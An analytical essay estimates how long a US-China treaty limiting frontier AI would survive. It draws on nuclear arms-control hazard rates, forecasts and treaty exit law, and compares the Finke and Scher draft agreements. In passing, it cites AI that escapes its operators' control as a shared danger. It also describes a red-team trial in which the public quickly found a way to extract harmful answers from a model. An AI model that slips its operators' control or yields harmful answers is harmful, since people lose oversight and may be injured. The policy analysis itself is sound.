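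Cameron's history makes it harder still to separate changes related to a treaty from unrelated ones. If leaders sign a treaty partly to settle the future of Germany or to win an election, then a change in German politics or a lost election affects the treaty's original purpose, even though it has nothing to do with warheads.

A more useful test is whether different limits or better inspections could have kept the government in. They could not have done so in the cases of the air strikes on Yugoslavia, the Cuban brigade that led to the cancellation of the 1979 meeting on arms sales, and Pelosi's trip. They could in principle have kept India and the landmine states in, but the terms those states wanted would have gutted the treaties or required other countries to disarm. Settling the dispute over American launchers might have helped with Russia, but Moscow's condition was a change in American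 support for Ukraine, which no inspection schedule could provide. SALT II is the hardest case to classify, because better terms and a bigger defence budget might have won over enough senators in the autumn of 1979, but probably not in January 1980.

The label "linkage reversal" therefore works better as a judgement about what could have fixed the problem than as a description of motive. If the stricter reading excludes SALT II and New START as mixed cases, six linkage reversals remain, and none of them affected a treaty in force. But excluding those two also removes the only evidence that limits outlast inspections when the dispute is about something other than the treaty.

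## Estimating how long a commitment on frontier AI would last

The fifteen reversals can show how common each cause of reversal was among them, but not how often states reverse commitments, because they leave out every commitment that held. Estimating that rate requires a list of commitments chosen without regard to how they ended, and a record of how long each one was at risk of reversal.

The eight nuclear treaties that Washington and Moscow have signed since 1972 make a short list of that kind. The Arms Control Association lists the dates of seven, including the INF Treaty, which covered shorter-range missiles than the others. NTI gives the dates for the eighth, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The durations below run from entry into force until the treaty expired, was replaced, or lost a party's full participation.

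| Treaty | Entry into force | End of the count | Treaty-years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement | 3 October 1972 | 3 October 1977 | 5.00 | Expired |
| ABM Treaty | 3 October 1972 | 13 June 2002 | 29.69 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| SALT II | Never | None | 0 | Carter shelved it after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| INF Treaty | 1 June 1988 | 2 August 2019 | 31.17 | The United States withdrew over Russian and Chinese missiles |
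| START I | 5 December 1994 | 5 December 2009 | 15.00 | Expired |
| START II | Never | None | 0 | Russia dropped it when the ABM Treaty ended |
| SORT | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 | 7.68 | New START replaced it |
| New START | 5 February 2011 | 21 February 2023 | 12.04 | Russia suspended it, and it expired in 2026 |
| Total | | | 100.58 | |

### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a commitment still in force will end. The estimate is the number of endings divided by the number of treaty-years. Expiry on the agreed date and replacement by a new treaty don't count as endings, because neither government reversed its position. The treaty-years still include the years those treaties lasted, because either government could have withdrawn in any of them.

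Russia's suspension of New START is the only linkage event, so the linkage rate is 1 ÷ 100.58, or about 1 percent a year. Adding the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties, which were weapon-driven, gives a rate for endings of every kind of 3 ÷ 100.58, or about 3 percent a year.

A treaty with a 3 percent risk of ending each year has a 97 percent chance of surviving the first year and about a 94 percent chance of surviving the first two (0.97 × 0.97). At a constant rate h, the chance of surviving t years is exp(−h × t), so at 3 percent the chance of surviving five years is exp(−0.15), or about 86 percent.

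A new treaty also has to enter into force, and six of the eight did. With a 3 percent annual risk after that, the chance that a newly signed treaty takes effect and is still standing five years later is 0.75 × exp(−0.15), or about 65 percent. Most of the risk comes before entry into force. A one-in-four chance of failing at that stage lowers the odds of survival as much as almost ten years at 3 percent a year. Disputes over other issues account for at most one of the two failures, SALT II.

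### How much the count can support

One event in 100 treaty-years gives a standard 95 percent interval of about 0.025 to 5.5 percent a year. At the low end, linkage would end a treaty about once in 4,000 treaty-years, which is hard to believe of any two rivals. At the high end, it would end about a quarter of treaties within five years. For all three endings together, the interval is roughly 0.6 to 8.7 percent a year. The chance of entering into force is also uncertain, because six successes in eight are consistent with a true chance of about 35 to 97 percent.

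Even the single linkage event is disputable, because Russia roughly kept to New START's limits after it stopped the inspections. If a treaty counts as standing while its limits hold, New START lasted until it expired, which brings the total to 103.5 treaty-years, and no treaty ended because of linkage.

The calculation also treats the treaty-years as more independent than they are. They all involve the same two states, and one decision can affect several treaties, as when the American exit from the ABM Treaty led Russia to abandon START II. The effective sample is therefore smaller than 100, and the interval should be wider.

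The formula also assumes that a treaty runs the same risk in its first year as in its thirtieth. No party left or suspended any of the six treaties during its first ten years. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years before the United States withdrew, and Russia suspended New START after 12. All six completed their first five years, so a direct count gives a newly signed treaty a 75 percent chance of doing the same, somewhat better than the calculated 65 percent. The difference may be luck, since at a constant rate of 3 percent a year, six treaties would get through their early years without a withdrawal or suspension about one time in five. But it is also plausible that the risk rises as a treaty gets older, because the weapons and threats it was written for change.

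Treaties with no end date leave more time for this to happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on advanced AI, notes that such treaties end when a later one supersedes them or when parties withdraw, and gives the INF Treaty as an example. The ABM Treaty also had no end date, and it ended when the United States withdrew.

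### The years since 2014

Relations between Washington and Moscow have been much worse since Russia seized Crimea in 2014. *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Arms Control*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline by Masters and Baumgartner, treats that year as the end of Obama's attempted "reset" and the start of a new period of rivalry. Only the INF Treaty and New START were in force after the beginning of 2014. They account for 14.7 treaty-years and two endings, one of them through linkage. That is a rate of 13.6 percent a year for all endings and 6.8 percent for linkage alone, compared with 1.2 percent for all endings in the 86 treaty-years before 2014.

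At the later rate, a treaty in force has a 51 percent chance of lasting five years. For a newly signed treaty, the chance falls to 38 percent because it may never enter into force.

The 2014 starting point was chosen with hindsight, and the sample is tiny. If the risk had been constant since 1972, at least two of the three endings would have fallen in this short window about 6 percent of the time. That is suggestive, but weaker than it looks, because nobody would have picked the window if no treaties had ended in it. The two treaties were also getting old by then, so the effects of age and bad relations are hard to separate. However, the eight treaties leave out some setbacks from the same years that suggest a higher risk, such as the American withdrawal in 2020 from the Open Skies Treaty, which let many countries fly reconnaissance aircraft over one another.

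The later years are probably the better guide to relations between great powers today, but they cover only Washington and Moscow. The United States and China, whose agreement on frontier AI would matter most, have never had a treaty limiting strategic weapons, so there are no treaty-years for them.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Many writers on AI governance draw lessons from nuclear history, and many others object to the analogy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw such lessons. Critics say that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

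Hatz accepts most of these differences but still finds the comparison useful. Even if the two technologies aren't much alike, the comparison gives researchers a vocabulary for talking about deterrence and stability, helps them avoid schemes that failed, and makes ambitious proposals thinkable.

Applying the missile treaties' hazard rate of 3 percent a year to AI treaties assumes that the same forces act on both with about the same strength, and Hatz's defence of the analogy doesn't extend that far. It is better to treat the missile figure as a starting point and adjust it up or down for each difference that matters, though the size of each adjustment is a judgement.

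Changes in the value of the technology are the strongest reason to expect a commitment on AI to be shorter-lived than past arms treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty once it wanted defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, and left the INF Treaty partly because China had built a large force of the banned missiles. Those missile threats took decades to develop. In AI, a limit set in one year may apply to very different systems two years later, and a government that thinks it is about to pull ahead has the most to gain from leaving. If the military and commercial situation around AI changes as much in four years as it did around missiles in thirty, the weapon-driven rate of withdrawal rises from 2 percent a year to 15 percent.

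Rising capability can also make governments more cautious, as it probably did when the Trump administration moved towards overseeing the strongest American models in 2026. A treaty that let the parties revise its limits might gain support as AI systems became more alarming.

Private firms probably make an AI treaty somewhat less secure on balance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, take up a point that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI and may give less weight to national interests. A company could therefore put its government in breach of a treaty without the government knowing. Firms also lobby, as Nvidia did over chip sales to China. But companies with customers in both countries have a reason to want calm relations, so firms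 could either increase or reduce linkage.

**Verification.** Arms inspectors have solved hard problems when there was something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give an example from the INF Treaty, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, a Soviet missile that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but according to Fujimoto and Benz, the methods so far don't produce evidence that all experts would accept.

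The problem is easier if a treaty limits chips and data centres, which are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study Hatz summarises, argues that checking such a treaty could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, provided governments develop the methods early. Other work in Hatz's review points out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation, and that a trained model can be copied and released.

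Immature verification raises the risk of both kinds of reversal. Suspicions of cheating would be harder to settle, as they were with Russia's 9M729 missile. A political quarrel would also do more damage. When Russia stopped inspections under New START, American satellites could still count silos and submarines, which left some basis for mutual restraint. If an AI treaty depended on inspections and shared data, stopping those might leave each side with almost no way to check what the other was doing.

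The post-2014 linkage rate of about 7 percent seems a better starting point here than 1 percent, because the main disputes between Washington and Beijing are closely tied to AI. Most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and the trade dispute is partly about who may buy them. Xi told Trump to "do right thing" on Taiwan during the Shenzhen meetings, according to a Nikkei headline carried in *APEC live* (2026), and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disagreements over AI chips and export controls remained open. Raising the rate for rivalry alone would be double counting, because the missile record already includes plenty of superpower hostility.

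Shared danger is the best argument that a commitment on frontier AI would last longer. A limit on missiles protects a country only from its rival, but some limits on AI would also protect it from its own systems, if those systems could help criminals make weapons or escape their operators' control. A government that believed this would want to keep the limit even if it was furious with the other party or the other party cheated a little.

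A shared danger can protect a commitment only if governments believe in the danger. Hatz notes that several writers see no event in AI comparable to Hiroshima, after which nobody doubted what the bomb could do. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of the bomb. They think a similar basis for AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability means. Shared danger also failed to protect climate talks and military contacts from the quarrel over Taiwan in 2022. It seems to protect limits better than meetings, since the ceilings of SALT II and New START largely outlasted the diplomacy around them. For a binding limit, shared danger might reduce the linkage rate from 7 percent to around 5.

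| Basis of the estimate | Linkage, per year | Other causes, per year | Still standing five years after entry into force | Same, from signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight treaties since 1972 | 1% | 2% | 86% | 65% |
| Treaties in force since 2014 | 6.8% | 6.8% | 51% | 38% |
| Adjusted for AI | 5% | 15% | 37% | 28% |

The last row is a rough guess based on the reasoning above, and it is most sensitive to the 15 percent figure. Halving that figure to 7.5 percent raises the chance of lasting five years in force from 37 to 54 percent, while removing linkage raises it only to 47 percent. Once a treaty is in force, outside quarrels would probably be a smaller threat to it than changes in the technology.

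The risk before entry into force could also be different for AI. American presidents can make non-binding arms control commitments that may not need the Senate's approval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). An AI deal in that form would avoid the fate of SALT II, which the Senate never approved, but would have none of the protection that being in force seems to provide.

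### Published forecasts of a treaty

The treaty discussed here does not exist. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of questions on the online forecasting platform Metaculus, includes one on whether the United States and China will be party to an AI treaty that controls or monitors AI development. Its 140 forecasters gave a 16 percent chance by 2030 and 25 percent by 2035. The question, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), requires only that both countries sign, so a treaty that never entered into force would count.

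Forecasters have become more doubtful about an AI treaty since Metaculus opened its question *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* in March 2024. An early forecast from only 19 people put the chance at 35 percent by 2030 and 71 percent by 2040. Later forecasts for 2030 ranged from 16 to 20 percent. On a separate Metaculus question about a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, 29 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the US and China would sign before 2030. The lower figure makes sense, since a government gives up much less by accepting monitoring than by agreeing to stop development.

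The forecast chance of signature by 2030 is 16 percent, and a signed treaty has an estimated 65 percent chance of taking effect and lasting five years. The chance of both is about 10 percent, or about 4 percent with the AI adjustment. For the narrower treaty limiting artificial general intelligence, the adjusted figure is between 1 and 2 percent. These figures may be slightly too low, because two governments willing to sign would probably be on better terms than usual, or more frightened.

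The forecasts deserve modest weight because few people answered the narrower question, and the answers to the broader one may predate the agreements of September 2026. An AI incident alarming enough to change minds in both governments would immediately make the forecasts obsolete, and such an incident is also the most likely way for a treaty to come about.

### Forecasts for the incident channel

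The commitments that exist now are the AI dialogue and the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026. Talks break off much more easily than treaties, so the treaty rate is the wrong one for them. Better comparisons are the strategic stability talks that Washington opened with Russia in 2021 and ended in 2022, and China's nuclear consultations and AI talks with the Biden administration, which each stopped after one round. These three cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because they come to mind only because they stopped, but they make an annual risk of breakdown of a third or more believable.

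How the US-China AI channel would fare in a crisis depends partly on which Chinese ministry considers it its own. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Commerce Ministry as saying the two sides held their first AI dialogue that September under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that four days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as integral to a relationship of "strategic stability". When Beijing uses that phrase, it includes the issue of Taiwan.

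The difference matters because China's countermeasures after Nancy Pelosi's visit in 2022 hit climate, crime and military contacts but not trade. If Beijing treats the AI dialogue as a trade matter, a Taiwan crisis may not affect it, but a tariff fight could stop it. If Beijing treats it as a matter of strategic stability, an arms sale could be enough to stop it. Washington has tried to limit the exposure to trade disputes. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal he made in New York that month, although the negotiation was part of the trade talks.

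The forecasts below are judgements. The Taiwan crisis forecast has the closest precedent, and the trade war forecast has the weakest.

| If this happens | Forecast | Signs to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A Taiwan crisis as serious as that of August 2022 | 65% that China suspends the AI dialogue within a month, 35% that it also closes the incident channel | Beijing publishes a list of countermeasures that includes AI, or one that again leaves out trade |
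| Washington goes ahead with the pending arms sale to Taiwan, without a wider crisis | 25% that China postpones the next AI session | Chinese officials complain of the "political atmosphere" or stop answering proposals for dates |
| The trade truce lapses in early 2027 and both sides bring back their suspended controls | 60% that the next session slips by three months or more | The American rule on subsidiaries or China's October 2025 controls return, and the Treasury cancels other meetings |
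| None of these happens before the end of 2027 | 60% that the dialogue holds at least two more sessions | The governments name contact officials and publish a definition of an incident |

China is less likely to stop AI talks over an arms sale to Taiwan than over a visit like Pelosi's. It went ahead with the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, weeks after Congress had approved military financing for Taiwan, probably because it wanted to raise its objections to chip controls.

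In a full crisis, China would probably suspend the dialogue first, because cancelling a meeting is visible and gives up little. Closing an incident line is a harder choice, since the line might be needed that week, but China cancelled talks on military safety at sea in 2022, when the risk of a collision near Taiwan was rising. If Beijing suspends the AI dialogue, it has perhaps a 60 percent chance of resuming within 18 months. The climate talks resumed after 11 months and the military channels after 15, but the nuclear consultations have not resumed in the same form since 2023.

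Some of the evidence should be available before any crisis. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government as saying the next exchange would take place "in November 2026" and the White House as saying "by November 2026". If they miss that deadline without explanation, it would suggest that they wanted the dialogue mainly as something to announce at the summit. A better test would be whether one government answers the other's routine alert about a minor incident within hours, in a month when they are arguing about something else. If officials have never used the line in ordinary times, they are unlikely to trust a message sent on it while Chinese missiles are landing off Taiwan.

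## How an AI treaty could be written to survive outside quarrels

An AI treaty could not stop its members from quarrelling over Taiwan or tariffs, but its terms could set out what an angry member may lawfully do about the treaty, and make some of those choices slow or difficult.

### The law of leaving

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found that 70 percent of a random sample of agreements had a withdrawal clause and 19 percent had an escape clause, which lets a member set a duty aside without leaving. Only 13 agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause, or end date.

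Exit terms vary widely. As Huikuri (2023) notes, a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, while the Paris Agreement on climate change barred exit for three years and then required a year's notice. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member leaves.

Arms treaties usually have an "extraordinary events" clause, like the one in the ABM Treaty, that lets a state decide for itself whether events justify leaving. A government angry about trade can therefore withdraw if it can plausibly link its complaint to the treaty's subject. The notice period was six months under START I and three months under New START. In 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), citing hostile American policy among other reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that many members still do not recognise that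 exit.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if every other party agrees. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 lets a state leave on its own only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give 12 months' notice.

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) traces Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to a disagreement among its drafters. Humphrey Waldock wanted to list the kinds of treaties that would continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties, but his colleagues could not agree on the list. An AI treaty with no exit clause would therefore probably bind its members for good, though a government that wanted to leave could argue otherwise. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave a UN human rights covenant that has no exit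 clause. The UN Secretary-General and the UN Human Rights Committee both rejected the attempt, on different legal grounds. A state that tries to leave against the rules remains a party and may be in breach.

Ukraine invoked Article 62, which covers unforeseen changes of circumstances, over landmines. The article applies only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms the duties that remain. A trade embargo would almost certainly fail this test, because a country's duties under a limit on AI training are the same whether or not it can sell its steel. Finke thinks the most likely valid case would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Under Article 63, even breaking off diplomatic relations leaves a treaty's duties in place unless the treaty cannot work without those relations.

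These rules may not bind the United States, which never ratified the Vienna Convention. Helfer reports that scholars disagree about whether Article 56 has become customary law, which would bind non-members too.

An exit clause is therefore the easiest lawful way for an angry state to leave, but omitting it could keep states from joining at all. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the usual theory that the clause insures a state against others leaving or conditions changing, and that a long notice period protects it from other states' sudden opportunism. Koremenos also sees notice periods as a guard against opportunism and, according to Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019), found longer ones in treaties where the main problem is enforcement. Enforcement would also be the main problem in a treaty limiting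 AI. Governments would value the insurance highly because their views of AI may change faster than their views of most other subjects.

### Two proposals for ending an AI agreement

Finke starts from a treaty that caps the computing power developers may use to train a model. Its members are the NATO countries and China, and some countries outside it are less able to build frontier AI. Finke examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled. They mainly cover states that want to leave early.

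Finke's agreement would last five years. During that time a new organisation would write "relaxation conditions", which the world would have to meet before the cap rose. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The plan is modelled on the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and left binding cuts to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike that convention, Finke's agreement would impose its cap from the start, because AI is developing much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

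The conditions for lifting the cap would be hard to write, because the ones that best capture the danger are the hardest to check. The treaty could require an AI system that resists attempts to extract harmful answers. In a trial that Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases, but when the developer opened a challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. Members could instead wait for a period without AI accidents, but anyone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one.

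A member could also leave Finke's agreement because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke derives that figure from a scenario in which an outside state acquires enough chips to match the members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a site using a gigawatt of power would take 12 months. Four months' notice would let members resume training in time to stay ahead. This notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements analysed in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010).

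Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no outside rival, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships and allowed no exit before the end of 1936. But Japan gave notice in December 1934, in time to end the treaty on the earliest possible date. A fixed term can hold a state until it expires, but a quarrel can still lead the state to leave then.

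*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a full draft treaty. It aims to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task until doing so is safe. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations (a trillion trillion arithmetic steps) and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

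| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, then agreed conditions, a two-year extension or an end | Unlimited, with a review every three years |
| Notice to leave | 4 months | 12 months |
| What a departing state gives up | Nothing specified | Its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |
| Main reason to comply | Reputation | Access to chips, then sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force |
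| Who settles disputes | Left open | The United States and China, by consensus |

Finke proposes a quick exit because an outsider might catch up while the members are bound. Scher and colleagues worry that a member will leave and build a superintelligence, so they propose a slow exit that removes the means to do it. Their terms would be much harder to carry out, since a government determined to leave has little reason to hand over its chips first. They concede in their commentary on the draft that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

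### A suspension over a trade embargo

Suppose two rival states, Arden and Belmar, lead an AI treaty that caps training. Arden then places a trade embargo on Belmar. Belmar shuts inspectors out of its data centres but says it is still keeping to the cap, much as Russia did with New START.

Belmar hasn't withdrawn from the treaty, so no notice period starts. Its legal case for keeping the cap but dropping the inspections is weak, because under Article 44 of the Vienna Convention a state can normally suspend only a whole treaty, unless the treaty allows otherwise. The embargo doesn't help its case either, because an embargo breaks no promise about AI.

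If inspections are essential to the treaty's purpose, Belmar has committed a material breach, and Article 60 lets Arden suspend its own duties in response. In a treaty with many members, Arden could do this alone if the breach specially affected it or radically changed every member's position. Being unable to inspect one of the two leading AI powers would probably meet that test. Arden would normally have to give three months' warning, except in cases of special urgency. It should also object in writing on the first day, even if it plans to wait before acting, because under Article 45 a state that appears to accept a breach can lose the right to act on it.

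Finke's agreement would not help Arden much, because leaving it takes four months and Arden would have to keep to the cap throughout. The Scher draft works faster at first. Belmar would have to acknowledge Arden's complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The matter would then go to an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and the draft gives the first seats on it to the United States and China. If Arden and Belmar held those seats, Belmar could block both an inspection of its own site and a finding that it had broken the treaty.

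The draft's penalties also suit this quarrel badly, because they begin with trade restrictions and a trade restriction started it. The draft eventually allows members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if they have credible evidence of prohibited work, but that evidence is much harder to get without inspectors. If Belmar had nuclear weapons, Arden would be very unlikely to try any of these.

### How long the others could wait

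Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their top speed, would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. Ten thousand chips would need about 28 hours. The table also covers a training run 100 times larger.

| Chips running without inspectors | Time to reach the draft's limit | Time for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
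| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |

The real times would be longer, because these assume that the chips work together perfectly, but chips newer than the H100 would shorten them. Crossing the limit would not be a disaster in itself, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times that much computation. The column for the larger run is a better guide to when Belmar might gain a serious advantage, though nobody knows what size of run would be dangerous. That size also falls every year as training methods improve, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling threefold a year.

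If Belmar has 100,000 chips running, Arden has roughly 12 days before a much larger model could exist. Waiting five days for Belmar's explanation would leave Arden about a week to decide what to do. Finke's four-month figure is the time an outsider needs to build a data centre, so it doesn't apply to Belmar, which already has several.

Arden could wait much longer if Belmar's chips were off. Satellites can spot data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s by their size, power lines and heat. They can probably show whether such a site is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The Scher draft requires members to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. If Belmar did that, Arden would have to worry only about hidden chips, and 1,000 of those would need more than three years for the larger run. Arden could then probably wait about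 three months, until the draft's next quarterly chip register was due. After that, it would know less and less about where Belmar's chips were.

A rule that data centres must shut down when inspectors are absent would therefore give members more time, and Arden could check compliance from space. The rule would also make Belmar's protest hurt its own companies, which would lose their AI services. But it could penalise states that had done nothing wrong. The pandemic stopped New START inspections, and a strict rule would have turned that into a treaty crisis. Members would need to agree on a substitute for inspections in such cases, like cameras or reruns of declared work.

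An AI treaty needs two notice periods, a long one for a member that wants to leave over a quarrel and one of only days for a member that can no longer see what its rival is doing. The long period gives tempers time to cool, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state take back its notice before it takes effect, as North Korea did with the NPT in 1993. China reopened its climate talks with Washington 11 months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so a 12-month notice period might have outlasted that quarrel, but a four-month one would not have. Article 60 allows treaties to set their own rules on breach, so the drafters could write in both periods.

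### Separate the treaty from trade, or tie it to trade

The main dispute over design is whether an AI treaty should stand alone or form part of a larger bargain. The case for separation is that trade disputes happen constantly. The American and Chinese trade truce has needed renewal every few months, and an AI treaty inside it would be at risk at each renewal. A separate treaty could state that its duties don't depend on what members do elsewhere.

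A state loses little by breaking a promise to keep a treaty separate from other disputes. Keeping them separate requires both sides to want it, and neither China in the climate talks nor Russia with New START did.

Some would tie the treaty to trade and chip supply so that leaving it would hurt. Research on alliances by Leeds and Savun and by Poast suggests that promises hold up better when the same agreement includes benefits. In the Scher draft, the benefit is access to chips, which only members could buy. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or members could keep important hardware in third countries, which could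 seize it.

But anything that one member can withhold over AI, it can also withhold over something else. A government that could turn off its rival's data centres would be tempted to threaten to do so during a tariff fight, and a rival that feared this would never install the switch. Withholding chips also gives less leverage over a state that learns to make its own, as China is trying to do. Terms that make a treaty hard to leave may be difficult to negotiate as well. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that agreements among many states are more likely than two-party ones to be easy to leave, and an AI treaty would eventually need many members.

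There is also a case for leaving punishments out of the text. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes do this deliberately, and contrasts the NPT, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements of the 1960s, which had detailed ones. Scher and colleagues argue instead that spelling out the consequences deters cheating and makes force harder to misuse. Leaving punishments unwritten seems more realistic for two nuclear powers, because neither would sign a text that authorised strikes on its own territory, and both would know that such strikes were possible anyway.

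The Scher draft allows members to buy chips from one another but doesn't oblige any member to sell. Arden could stop selling chips to Belmar over a steel dispute without breaking the treaty, and Belmar would lose its main reason to stay in it.

A better treaty would let members cut off another member's chip supply for breaking the treaty, but not over any other dispute. If Arden embargoed chips over another dispute, it would be in breach, and Belmar could make a lawful complaint before considering closing its data centres to inspectors. However, Washington would have to stop using chip controls as a bargaining tool, as it used them in the 2025 exchange for Chinese magnets. An inspected cap on training would serve only part of the controls' purpose, because China could still use the chips for military work that involved no large training runs. Washington would probably accept the arrangement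 only for chips in monitored data centres.

### Keeping the treaty running during a quarrel

Outside quarrels mostly stop things that need somebody's active consent. Finke's agreement would need consent to continue after five years, so an angry member could end it by refusing. It would be safer for the cap to continue unless the members agreed to change it. Money and staff should also continue by default. In the Scher draft, the Executive Council adopts the budget and appoints the director-general by consensus, so a member could block the inspectors' funding without renouncing the treaty. Last year's budget could roll over whenever the council failed to agree on a new one.

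National law can add to this by requiring a vote before the state can leave. In 2017 South Africa revoked its notice to leave the International Criminal Court after a South African court ruled that the government had needed parliament's approval.

Finke objects that an agreement with no end condition may continue after the danger has passed. A state that disliked the agreement would also be more likely to cheat if it saw no lawful way out. Regular reviews would help only if the members could agree on changes, which is difficult during a quarrel. Permanence also gives the technology more time to outgrow the limits. The Scher draft partly deals with this by letting the director-general change the training limits for 30 days in an emergency, after which both great powers must approve the change.

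Engineers and inspectors could keep exchanging data even when their ministers are not speaking. Russia provided some evidence for this when it kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement after suspending New START. Putting routine AI notices in a small, separate agreement might protect them in the same way. But specialists follow orders, and in 2022 Moscow cancelled the meeting of New START's technical commission.

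**Verification without visits.** During a quarrel, a government can easily turn inspectors away at the border, but it would find it harder to remove equipment already installed in a building unnoticed. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world, and any gap in the signal is a warning. Members of an AI treaty could also wire data centres with slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, such a site could run existing models but could not train large new ones, so its owner would have to rewire it before cheating.

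The host can still unplug a camera, though, and a government in a trade war may suspect foreign sensors of spying. Scher and colleagues think that current chips have weaknesses that would let their owners evade remote monitoring. They expect it to take two to five years to develop monitoring hardware that can resist a state cheating in secret, and another year or two to fit it to existing chips. Until then, an AI treaty would depend on people inside the data centres. New methods could also make slow connections less of an obstacle to training models across scattered sites, which is one reason the Scher draft restricts research into such training.
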